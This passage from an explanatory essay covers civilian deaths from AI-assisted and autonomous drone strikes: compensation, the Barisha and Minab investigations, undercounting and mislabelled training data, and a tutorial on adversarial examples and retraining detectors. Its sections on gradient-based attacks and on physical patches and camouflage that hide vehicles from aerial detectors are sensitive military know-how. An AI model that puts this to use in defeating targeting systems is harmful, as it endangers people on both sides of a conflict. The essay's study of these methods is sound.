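| $2,500 (usual limit in Iraq) | Certain | $2,500 | 8 |
| $2,500 | 1 in 35 | About $71 | A quarter of one |

In the last row, the army loses more money on the drone than on the person it kills.

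Whether this changes what an army does depends on how much being careful costs, which can be estimated from the earlier threshold example. At the medium threshold, 100 drones attack 42 military and 11 civilian vehicles. At the high threshold, the army needs about 136 drones to attack the same number of military vehicles, but they attack only about 2 civilian ones. The army therefore uses about 36 extra drones to spare about 9 civilian vehicles, or about 4 drones for each. At $300 per drone, sparing one civilian vehicle costs about $1,200.

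If one person dies in each civilian vehicle, an army that cares only about money will choose the high threshold when it expects to pay more than $1,200 per death. It would have to expect to pay in about half of all cases if each payment were $2,500, but in only about 1 in 180 if each were $213,000. At the larger amount, even the low rate at which the US fund paid in 2020 and 2021 would be enough for the army to choose the high threshold.

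Cheaper drones therefore also reduce the cost of sparing civilians. If a drone with a good computer costs $1,000, sparing one civilian vehicle takes four drones and costs $4,000. That is more than a $2,500 payment, even if the army always paid. The calculation leaves out two further drawbacks of caution, the crews' time and the danger to soldiers from army trucks that survive longer. It also uses invented error rates for the higher thresholds. But $4,000 is a modest amount, and real payments could plausibly exceed it.

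Payments also encourage caution only if they come from someone who can change the threshold. The US pays from a central fund, so a unit that launches carelessly loses no money, and its commander may never hear about the claim. If Ukraine's commission someday pays families from frozen Russian reserves, this will hardly influence a drone crew in 2026, because one crew's actions barely change the total. An army could instead charge the payments to the unit or to the programme that developed the detector, but whichever one paid would then have a reason not to report deaths.

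### Whether payment buys silence

Critics object that a small payment lets a state treat a death as settled without explaining it. Governments have often required victims to give up any further claims, even if the attack later proves to have been a war crime. Victims of US airstrikes in Yemen had to do this before they could receive condolence money. People who have just lost their home or the family's only income, and who have no lawyer, are in a poor position to refuse. The Iran Air settlement, which was between states, also ended the case before the International Court of Justice could decide whether the attack was lawful.

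But families need money within days for funerals and hospital bills, and courts are slow. Survivors of the 2007 bombing at Chora waited fifteen years for their judgment, and the Iran Air families waited eight for their settlement. Delay can also affect the whole area. The bombing of Hawija left local people more dependent on Islamic State, and only the group's supporters could get medical aid.

A government can pay quickly without asking for a waiver. It could give every family a fixed sum within a few weeks, admit nothing, and subtract the money from any later court award. In the Chora case, the court ordered compensation even though the Dutch government had already paid those affected $10,000 ex gratia. A state that insists on a waiver therefore has some purpose other than meeting the family's immediate needs.

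The waiver may benefit the state more after a strike by an autonomous drone than after an ordinary airstrike. Investigators of an ordinary airstrike can question the pilot and the officers who approved the target, but when a drone has chosen its own target, the explanation may exist only in its recordings and the developers' test results, which the army holds. A lawsuit is one of the few ways a family could force the army to hand these over, and a family that signs the waiver gives up the right to sue.

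## How a civilian death is investigated and becomes training data

A family seeking payment has to show that someone died and whose weapon killed them. A developer trying to correct the drone's detector also needs the frames it processed, the software version and someone's judgment of what the detector should have done. The record of a death can therefore be enough for an army to pay the family but not enough for its developers to correct the detector.

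### From a report to a label

Before a civilian death can be used to retrain a detector, someone has to report it, the army has to match the report to one of its strikes, and investigators have to look for the cause. The army then has to save the sensor data and the software version, and a person has to label the image correctly. The table compares a drone that sends back video and a one-way drone like the V2U, which carries no radio and destroys itself.

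| Step | Drone that sends video home | One-way drone without a radio |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the death | Relatives, journalists or the crew | Only people on the ground |
| Matching it to a strike | Log with time and place of impact | Log with launch time and search area |
| Finding the cause | Video of the last seconds | Whatever survives in the wreck |
| Saving data and version | Everything at base | Version and settings at base, no images |
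| Labelling | "Bus", drawn on the recorded frame | No frame to label |

Even the first step, getting a death reported, often fails. In rural Somalia, the militant group al-Shabab forces the local phone company to suspend service, according to The Intercept (2023). Victims' relatives may also lack an internet connection or be afraid to speak.

Investigators match a report to a strike by comparing the time and place of the death with the army's log. Suppose an army sends 20 autonomous drones into the same 25 square kilometres within an hour, and a family there reports a burnt farm truck. Any of the 20 could have hit it. If half carried one version of the detector and half another, the army doesn't know which version caused the mistake.

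The military may reject a family's claim even when it matches a recorded strike. US Africa Command announced that a strike in Somalia on August 2, 2018, had killed four "terrorists" and no civilians. Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the strike, including witnesses, but the command internally assessed the allegation of civilian deaths as "non-credible", The Intercept reported.

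Even when a military admits a death, it may not look for a fault in the software. After Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student, was killed in Iraq in February 2024, US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in choosing the target. It then said it had "no way of knowing", although its technology chief had publicly credited Maven with helping to find targets that night. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that the US assessments the group has reviewed cover whether civilians were harmed but not the targeting technology. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, concludes in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the military isn't keeping a record of how it chose its targets.

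Central Command also said it had found no errors in its analysts' vetting. The missile hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi. If that car was the intended target and the software had labelled it correctly, the recording contains no labelling error to correct.

A one-way drone's warhead usually destroys its computer, and any parts that survive are left with the people under attack. Ukrainian investigators hold the Nvidia modules from Zaporizhzhia, for example, so the Russian developers who could retrain the detector don't have access to them. The best-preserved computers also come from drones that failed to explode, so most of the failures that are easiest to study killed nobody.

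The army still has a copy of the detector and the settings it chose before launch. If the developers learn that a drone hit a farm truck, they can photograph similar trucks and run the same version of the detector on the photos. A drone could also transmit one frame just before impact, when there is little reason left to conceal it. A compressed frame of about 100 kilobytes takes less than a second to send at one megabit per second. Jamming might block the transmission, and a radio adds weight and cost, but the frame could show the army what it had hit.

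### The Barisha strike of 2019

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, northwestern Syria. About 300 metres away, Barakat Barakat, a 35-year-old labourer and father of five, was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi reports that Maven detected the men's vehicle, which human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

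Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, whom Common Dreams identifies as cousins. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. People decided that it was a threat, and the military later stood by that decision. In a 14-page review, which the US broadcaster NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon, military reviewers concluded that the men had shown "hostile intent" by ignoring warning shots. But the shots came only seconds before the strike, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. Soldiers beside a dangerous raid may have had an honest reason to fear an approaching van, which could excuse them but doesn't make the passengers combatants.

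The reviewers also objected that photographs of the scene, including some of the burnt-out vehicle, had no metadata, the information in an image file about when and where the picture was taken. WhatsApp, Facebook and Twitter automatically remove it. The Just Security article, written by an Airwars employee, reports that the group found no question about metadata in 93 requests for information the military sent it in 2016 and 2017, and no sign of one in about 1,300 earlier reviews. The objection may have been a one-off, since a 2020 request about a civilian death didn't mention metadata and the military later accepted that death. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review of the Barisha strike but never released the results.

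The Pentagon rejected Barakat's account, so the official record still describes the van at Barisha as a hostile vehicle that Maven helped to find. If developers followed that record when using the video to train software to tell threats from bystanders, they would teach it that similar vans are hostile. Had the Pentagon accepted his account, they could have labeled the van as civilian. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained Maven on this video, but any military that labels its recordings according to its own findings risks training software on its mistakes.

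### The Minab school strike of 2026

The US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, left a much better record. The Tomahawk cruise missiles flew to a site that people had approved from a list, so investigators could examine the target's file and the chain of approvals. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

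Critics blamed AI in the days after the strike, but Albergotti wrote in March that analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images, and that AI would probably not have made the same error. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a New York Times report from the same month that attributed the strike to "human error in wartime". But it also cites a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

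In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the targeting database still listed it as military. One analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Before the war, Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, although it isn't clear why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

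The March and September accounts are compatible. Some people left a wrong entry in a database, and others trusted software to catch it. "Humans were to blame" is therefore true but incomplete, because reliance on the software may have weakened a check that people used to perform. The September account is limited because it comes from anonymous officials, and their description of many small mistakes by many people makes it hard to blame anyone in particular.

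The error was in a list, so retraining a target detector would not have prevented this strike, though connecting the two databases might have. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

Palantir made this change even though the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. Developers can correct software if the military admits the error internally, but families usually need a public admission. In the Barisha case, the internal review went against the victims, so neither the developers nor the families got the admission they needed.

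### What has come out about Minab

The Pentagon has been slow to publish anything about the school strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the attack. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

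By then the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold it until after the congressional elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could avoid this deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished, as it did in October.

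The findings were still secret on November 27, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Three days earlier, a Tehran court had held its first hearing on the families' civil claims against the United States.

Even the number of dead is uncertain. ABC Color lists 156 people: 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a clinic worker. The Los Angeles Times reports at least 123 children killed, and Iranian state media reported 168 deaths overall. About four months after the strike, AP found that there was still no public list of names. Its reporters had no access to the site, Iran had shut down the internet on the day of the attack, and relatives feared retribution if they spoke. Iran's government also used the dead in its propaganda, which gave outsiders another reason to doubt its figures.

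The military can choose to share its findings with families while keeping them from the public. An Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike. *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, from CBS News, reports that the US Army briefed at least three of their families in mid-November, in one case for about three hours, although it had not made the nearly 400-page investigation report public. Several relatives told CBS News that they were frustrated by the lack of accountability. The families in Minab have had no comparable explanation.

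### Who investigates at the Pentagon

The US military had started to build an organisation for this work. In August 2022, after the 2021 Kabul drone strike, the Biden administration announced the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan called for civilian-harm specialists at the military's commands and a shared system for recording incidents. According to Just Security, the plan would in theory improve the monitoring of civilian harm and make compensation easier to claim.

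Hegseth has dismantled most of these teams since 2025. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told the Los Angeles Times that he had reduced the staff of several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because the military chose not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

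The cuts probably matter a lot because the work is slow. If checking a target takes one hour, one person working 40 hours a week needs 25 weeks to check 1,000 targets, and ten people need two and a half weeks. Investigating a death after a strike usually takes much longer than an hour, because someone has to contact witnesses, compare logs and watch video.

Central Command says it still wants to reduce civilian harm, and it held a symposium on the subject in October. But a smaller staff can match fewer reports to strikes, so developers will have fewer confirmed errors to label.

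### How many deaths the military misses

Undercounting was a problem long before the cuts. In 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published *The Uncounted* in the New York Times Magazine, an investigation of airstrikes by the US-led coalition against Islamic State. They visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and interviewed survivors and neighbours. In the three areas where they tried to document every strike, about one in five of the 103 they counted had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. By visiting the sites, Khan and Gopal found many deaths that the coalition had missed, though three areas cannot represent the whole war.

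Counts by Airwars, which relies more on local reports and social media, also differ widely from official ones.

| Operations | Acknowledged by the US or its coalition | Airwars estimate | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, against Islamic State | 1,417 deaths | At least 8,300 deaths | At most 17% |
| Somalia | 5 deaths | 91 to 167 deaths | 3% to 5% |
| Somalia, counted by incident | 5 incidents | 37 incidents | 14% |

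Airwars may have misattributed some of the deaths in its figures or counted some fighters as civilians. But such errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. The military's report for 2021 listed no civilian harm in Syria, where Airwars had documented at least 17 incidents.

### When an army acknowledges 10 of 100 wrongful strikes

Suppose an army's drones wrongly attack 100 civilian vehicles and the army acknowledges 10 of the strikes, which is close to the share of incidents acknowledged in Somalia. Forty of the vehicles were buses on main roads, where passengers have phones and a hospital is nearby. The other 60 were farm trucks in areas without a phone signal. The army acknowledges 8 of the bus strikes and only 2 of the truck strikes. Suppose also that every drone sent back its pictures, which is the best case for the developers.

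| | Buses | Farm trucks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Acknowledged and labelled "civilian" | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not acknowledged | 32 | 58 | 90 |

If the developers throw away the other 90 recordings, they have a small and misleading sample. Buses make up 80% of the failures in it but 40% of all wrongful strikes, so the developers will probably work on buses first. Suppose they fix that problem completely and don't improve the detector on farm trucks at all. Over the same number of launches, the drones will again attack 60 farm trucks, and the army will again acknowledge 2 of these strikes. The official number of wrongful strikes falls by 80%, from 10 to 2, while the real number falls by only 40%, from 100 to 60.

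The result is worse if the army files the other 90 recordings as successful attacks and the developers label those vehicles "military". The training images now include 58 farm trucks with the wrong label and 2 with the right one. If the trucks look alike to the detector, it has to give them all the same score *p* for "military". Using the logarithmic loss described earlier, the total loss on these 60 images is

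−58 ln *p* − 2 ln(1 − *p*).

This is smallest when 58/*p* = 2/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 58/60, or about 0.97. The same calculation for the buses gives 32/40, or 0.80. Training therefore pushes both scores above a confidence threshold of 0.7, even though the developers included every failure the army acknowledged.

Developers can counteract this by adding correctly labelled pictures from other sources. With 240 ordinary photographs of farm trucks labelled "civilian", the best score falls to 58/300, or about 0.19. But this works only if the trucks in the new pictures resemble the ones the drones attacked. If the attacked trucks all carried hay under green tarpaulins and the new ones are empty, the detector can learn to tell the two groups apart and keep giving trucks with tarpaulins a high score.

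Developers can also correct the data statistically if they know how often the army acknowledges each kind of strike. They can discard the 90 doubtful recordings and give each acknowledged bus a weight of 5, because the army acknowledged one bus strike in 5, and each acknowledged farm truck a weight of 30, because it acknowledged one farm truck strike in 30. The weighted totals are then 40 buses and 60 farm trucks, which match the real numbers. To learn these rates, someone has to count the strikes independently, as Khan and Gopal did. The correction also makes the detector depend heavily on two pictures of farm trucks. If the army had acknowledged no farm truck strikes, there would be no pictures of them to weight.

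## Adversarial examples and how retraining on them works

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately searched for or altered so that the model gets it wrong. Developers who have no image that the detector gets wrong can make one, for example by altering photographs of farm trucks until the detector mistakes one for an army truck. They can then add that picture to the training images with the correct label, "civilian", and retrain the detector.

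A "failure case" is any recorded input or situation in which the system behaved wrongly, so the term is broader than "adversarial example". If a drone attacks a farm truck carrying hay under a green tarpaulin, the camera frame is a failure case but not an adversarial example, because the farmer covered the hay to keep it dry, not to fool the system. People often use "adversarial example" for both, since developers can retrain on either.

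Recorded failures show what goes wrong on real roads, but only in the cases that someone reports. An adversarial search can find weaknesses before an enemy does, but it also finds images that no drone will ever encounter. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and compared the search for them to hard-negative mining, an older practice in which developers pick out the training images a model does worst on and train it on them again. Unlike hard-negative mining, which can use only images the developers already have, an adversarial search creates new ones.

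### The definition

Let *x* be a picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. Let *y* be its correct label, θ the detector's weights and *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) the loss, which is larger the further the output is from the label. An attacker adds a change δ to the picture, one small number for each pixel value, and may choose δ only from an allowed set *S*. A common choice for *S* is every change that moves no value by more than a limit ε. The adversarial example is *x* + δ, where δ solves

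maximise *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over all δ in *S*.

Without the limit, the attacker could replace the farm truck with a picture of an army truck, and the detector would be correct to report one. If ε is small, people still see a farm truck, so any label other than *y* is still an error.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network. In tests on handwritten digits, tailored changes of about 0.06 per pixel made the networks get every digit wrong, while random noise about 16 times as large left roughly half correctly classified.

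### How invisible changes add up

A simple detector shows why tailored changes affect the output so much more than noise does. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the results, and reports an army truck if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of an army truck scores +0.6.

The attacker can change each pixel by 0.01, which is two to three steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale and hard to see. They darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0. The score falls from +0.6 to −0.4, and the detector no longer reports a truck. The opposite changes would raise a farm truck's score from −0.4 to +0.6, and the detector would report it as a target.

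If the attacker decided by coin toss whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth as much. Camera noise is random in a similar way, so ordinary test flights are unlikely to reveal this weakness.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. If the weights have an average size of *m* and there are *n* pixels, the score can shift by ε × *m* × *n*. The limit ε stays the same as pictures get larger, but *n* grows, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect.

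A real detector chains many sums together. But the calculus used to find how the loss depends on each weight also works for each pixel, so an attacker can hold the weights fixed and move every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues did this to images of digits in a single step, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range. Their network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

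They took this success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like one big sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks behave less like a sum in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The worked case shows how small changes can add up, but it probably doesn't fully explain why a detector with seven million weights is vulnerable.

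### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training tries to find weights that give a low loss even after the attacker has made the most damaging change:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

The average is over all training pictures. The maximum in the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the developers'. A computer works on the two in turn:

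1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most.
3. Give each altered image the label of the original, so that an altered farm truck still counts as "civilian".
4. Hold the altered images fixed and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on them.
5. Go back to step 1 and search again, because the new weights have different weaknesses.

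If developers generate adversarial examples only once and train the detector on them, it learns to resist attacks on its old weights. An attacker can then search for input changes that work on the new weights.

In the simple detector, the weights add up to 100 (ignoring their signs) and ε is 0.01, so the most damaging change lowers the army truck's score by 1.0. Training can reduce this drop by making the detector ignore thousands of pixels that each carry a little evidence. Suppose the retrained detector uses only 1,000 pixels, with weights of size 0.03, and gives the unaltered truck a score of +0.5. Its weights add up to 30, so the most damaging change lowers the score by 0.3, to +0.2. The detector now recognises the altered truck, but it is a little less confident about the unaltered one because it no longer uses some evidence that was weak but real.

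Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples in 2013. They mixed a pool of these examples into the ordinary training images and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. This lowered one small network's error on ordinary digits from 1.6% to under 1.2%. But the search for new examples was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues made the method practical by using their single step instead. Training this way cut their network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random changes of the same size, the error stayed between 86% and 91%, so the gain came from searching for the worst changes, not from adding noise.

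In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their work around the min-max formula and searched for adversarial changes in several small steps. They found that a network trained on large single-step changes could learn to handle those and still fail against a longer search. Small networks could not cope with training against a strong attacker, and some ended up giving the same answer for every picture, which is a drawback for drones because they carry small computers. Training also takes longer, since a seven-step search needs seven extra calculations each time the weights are updated.

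A low loss in step 4 is a guarantee only if the search found the worst allowed change, and researchers have often broken defences by searching in a new way. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside *S*.

### What adversarial training costs

Mądry and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. A normally trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. An adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8% of pictures altered by the strongest attack they tried.

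If the ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 15% of the pictures are attacked. The ordinary network makes 4.8 errors per 100 unaltered pictures and, on that assumption, 100 per 100 attacked ones, compared with 12.7 and 54.2 for the adversarially trained network.

Results have since improved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. By the same calculation, the robust model is better if more than about 7% of pictures are attacked. Bunzel also compared models with similar designs, to separate the effect of adversarial training from other differences. Adversarial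 training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the set of pictures and the kind of attack. Bunzel had to use a related design as a stand-in for about half of the models, and without those models the range is 4 to 14 points.

Object detectors have a harder task than classifiers because they must also find the object. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, trained a detector called SSD on about 16,000 everyday photographs of 20 kinds of object. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or draws badly placed rectangles. The table shows the scores for unaltered pictures and for three attacks not used in training.

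| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| Altered to create false detections | 0.7 | 32.6 |
| Altered to make objects vanish | 0.9 | 33.1 |
| Altered to change an object's label | 0.5 | 38.4 |

Adversarial training improved a detector's performance under attack from almost useless to poor, but lowered its score on unaltered pictures by nearly a fifth. Small design choices matter a great deal, and a version closer to the method's original recipe scored only 46.6 on unaltered pictures. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise reports that all the adversarial training schemes it reviewed for detectors reduced accuracy.

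For civilians, the rows on false detections and changed labels matter most, since these errors can make a farm truck a target. But farmers have no reason to attack a detector, so most civilian vehicles a drone passes are unaltered, and a robust detector may be less accurate on those. Mean average precision does not show whether it would flag more farm trucks or miss more army trucks, so an army would have to measure the two errors separately before claiming that adversarial training protects anyone.

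Lébé and colleagues also tried an approach that needs no adversarial examples. They built the detector so that a small change in the picture can change its classification scores only by a limited amount. On flight-simulator pictures of runways seen from approaching aircraft, the score on unaltered pictures fell only from 95.1 to 94.8, while the scores under four attacks rose from 1.6–16 to 20–48. On the everyday photographs, the same design lowered the score on unaltered pictures by 22 points, perhaps because finding one runway is easier than telling 20 kinds of object apart, which is closer to what a drone over a town has to do.

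### From pixels to painted trucks

An enemy on the ground can change the scene in front of a drone's camera but not individual pixels in the image, so the allowed set *S* here contains patterns that someone can print or paint. These patterns may be large and obvious to people, but they have to work when viewed from a moving drone. Researchers therefore search for a pattern that works on average over many simulated sizes, angles and lighting conditions.

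Developers who test a defence only on a computer may prepare for the wrong attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns that hide a car from an aerial detector. In simulation, patterns on the ground around the car worked best, lowering the detector's scores by up to 85.5%. Outdoors, a printed pattern on the roof worked better than the ground patterns, lowering the scores by about 66% to 80%. Adding simulated weather to the search for effective patterns did not reliably help.

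Camouflage covers more of the vehicle and has to work from more sides. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested it in a driving simulator at eight camera elevations from 0° to 60° and at every second degree around the car, a total of 1,440 views. The real-world tests used 1:24 scale model cars. A drone that dives steeply may see the roof from above 60°, so these views would miss part of its flight. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), who designed patterns for clothing in *VFACamou*, also name changing viewpoints, poses and light as the main difficulty when the camera is on a drone.

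An attacker may not need a copy of the drone's software. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that pictures designed to fool one network often fool another, even one trained on different images. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports vehicle camouflage that also worked in the physical world and on detectors that weren't used to design it. This is a serious weakness for a drone with a widely available detector such as YOLOv5, because anyone can test attacks on a similar model.

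Raising a detector's confidence threshold to spare civilians also makes it easier to hide from the detector. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested attacks on detectors using pictures that each show one person. When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the attacks' success rate rose from 67% to 84% against YOLO11s, a recent small detector, and from 41% to 68% against its successor, YOLO26s.

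Decoys, by contrast, are meant to attract attacks, so an inflatable or wooden truck may endanger anyone living nearby. Developers can photograph decoys and label them for retraining, but this cannot help much if a decoy looks just like a real truck from the air. The drone would then need other information, such as a heat image that shows whether the engine is warm.

Weather can cause detectors to fail without any deliberate attack, often through distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on a standard set of aerial photographs altered with 19 kinds of damage, including fog, snow and motion blur, each at five strengths. A second test set added clouds from real satellite images. The detectors, trained only on clear images, did worse, though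 some designs held up better than others. Training on damaged images helps, but earlier research reviewed in the paper found that the benefit carried over poorly to other kinds of damage, so a detector trained on fog may still fail in blowing snow.

### An aerial experiment with a few hundred pictures

Most experiments use tens of thousands of pictures, far more than an army is likely to have from the scene of a mistake. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used a few hundred to try to protect car detectors against patches on a car's roof that hide it from the detector. One set had 843 pictures from a fixed camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. Another had 541 pictures that a drone took over a car park.

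The researchers first tried adversarial training on the small set and found it so unstable that they left the results out of their tables. Their method, ARMOR, avoids the search for worst-case changes. It puts patches of random pixels on the cars in the training pictures and blacks out everything around them, so that the detector has to rely on the cars themselves. The table gives each detector's average score for the real cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for a detection. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means further training on the local pictures, with simulated weather but no defence against patches.

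| Test | No local training | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, patch designed against the original detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, patch designed against the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed patch on a real car | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone, patch designed against the original detector | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
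| Drone, patch designed against the detector under test | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Moving model cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving model cars, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the detector better at finding cars but not much safer from a determined attacker. In the street test, it scored no better against a patch designed for it than the original detector did. ARMOR did much better with little downside, and the gain held for printed patches. It also worked on a detector small enough for a drone, with only three million weights.

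ARMOR's scores against the patch designed for it averaged 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars scored below 0.5 and were missed. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack, the strongest version lowered the average to 0.48. Tests on the model cars also showed a weakness that had not appeared with the street pictures. With motion blur and no patch, ARMOR's score fell to 0.65 while ordinary fine-tuning stayed at 0.95, probably because blur changes the look of the cars that ARMOR had learned to rely on.

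The study is good evidence that developers can improve a detector's resistance to patches by training it on a few hundred pictures. But it concerns hiding cars, not making them look like targets, and its detectors had only one class, so it is weak evidence that the same training would stop a detector from mistaking a farm truck for an army truck.

### Retraining after a wrongful strike

Suppose a drone has attacked the farm truck carrying hay under a tarpaulin, and the army has the frame and knows which version of the detector the drone used. No army has published its procedure for such a case, but the steps below follow ordinary machine learning practice.

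The developers first run the same version of the model on the recorded frame. If it gives the truck a high score as a military vehicle, they have reproduced the error; otherwise, something else may have caused it. Without a recorded frame, they have to restage the scene with a similar truck and load and photograph it from the drone's height and angle.

One frame is not enough to train on, because the detector could learn to recognise just that picture, so the developers make variants. They might photograph 200 farm trucks with covered loads from eight directions and three heights, which gives 4,800 pictures, and use software to add fog, dusk or blur. Wang and colleagues made ten copies of each street picture and added random weather to each copy, which raised the average score for unpatched cars from 0.89 to 0.96. The developers can also run an adversarial search over plausible changes, such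 as the colour of the tarpaulin or the shape of the load, to find the farm trucks that the detector rates most likely to be military.

They should set aside half of the trucks for testing, rather than half of the pictures. Otherwise the same truck could appear in both halves, and the test would partly measure how well the detector remembers trucks it was trained on. The 2,400 test pictures would show only 100 different trucks. Even if the detector got all of them right, its true error rate for such trucks could be as high as 3%. With 2,400 pictures, each of a different truck, that limit would be near 0.1%.

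The new training set also needs ordinary pictures. If every tarpaulin in it covers hay and is labeled "civilian", the detector may learn that tarpaulins mean civilians, and the enemy can then hide army trucks under them. The developers have to add army trucks with covered loads, farm trucks without them, and buses, cars and empty roads as negatives (pictures where the right answer is "no target").

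They then fine-tune the detector by adjusting its existing weights in small steps. The loss measures errors only on the pictures in the current batch, so it doesn't penalize the detector for forgetting what it learned from other pictures. If the batches contain only hay trucks, the weights can drift until the detector gets worse at recognizing buses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old training pictures into every batch.

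Finally, the developers rerun all the old tests, which software engineers call regression tests, to find out which abilities the detector has lost. The table uses invented figures to compare the version that attacked the truck with two retrained ones. The developers trained version 6 on the hay trucks alone and version 7 on a mixture of new and old pictures. The last row assumes a town with 19,900 civilian vehicles, as in the earlier example, of which 1 in 100 is a farm truck with a covered load.

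| Test | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered farm trucks wrongly flagged, of 100 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Other civilian vehicles wrongly flagged, of 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 9 |
| Covered army trucks found, of 100 | 90 | 35 | 84 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged in the whole town | 257 | 497 | 183 |

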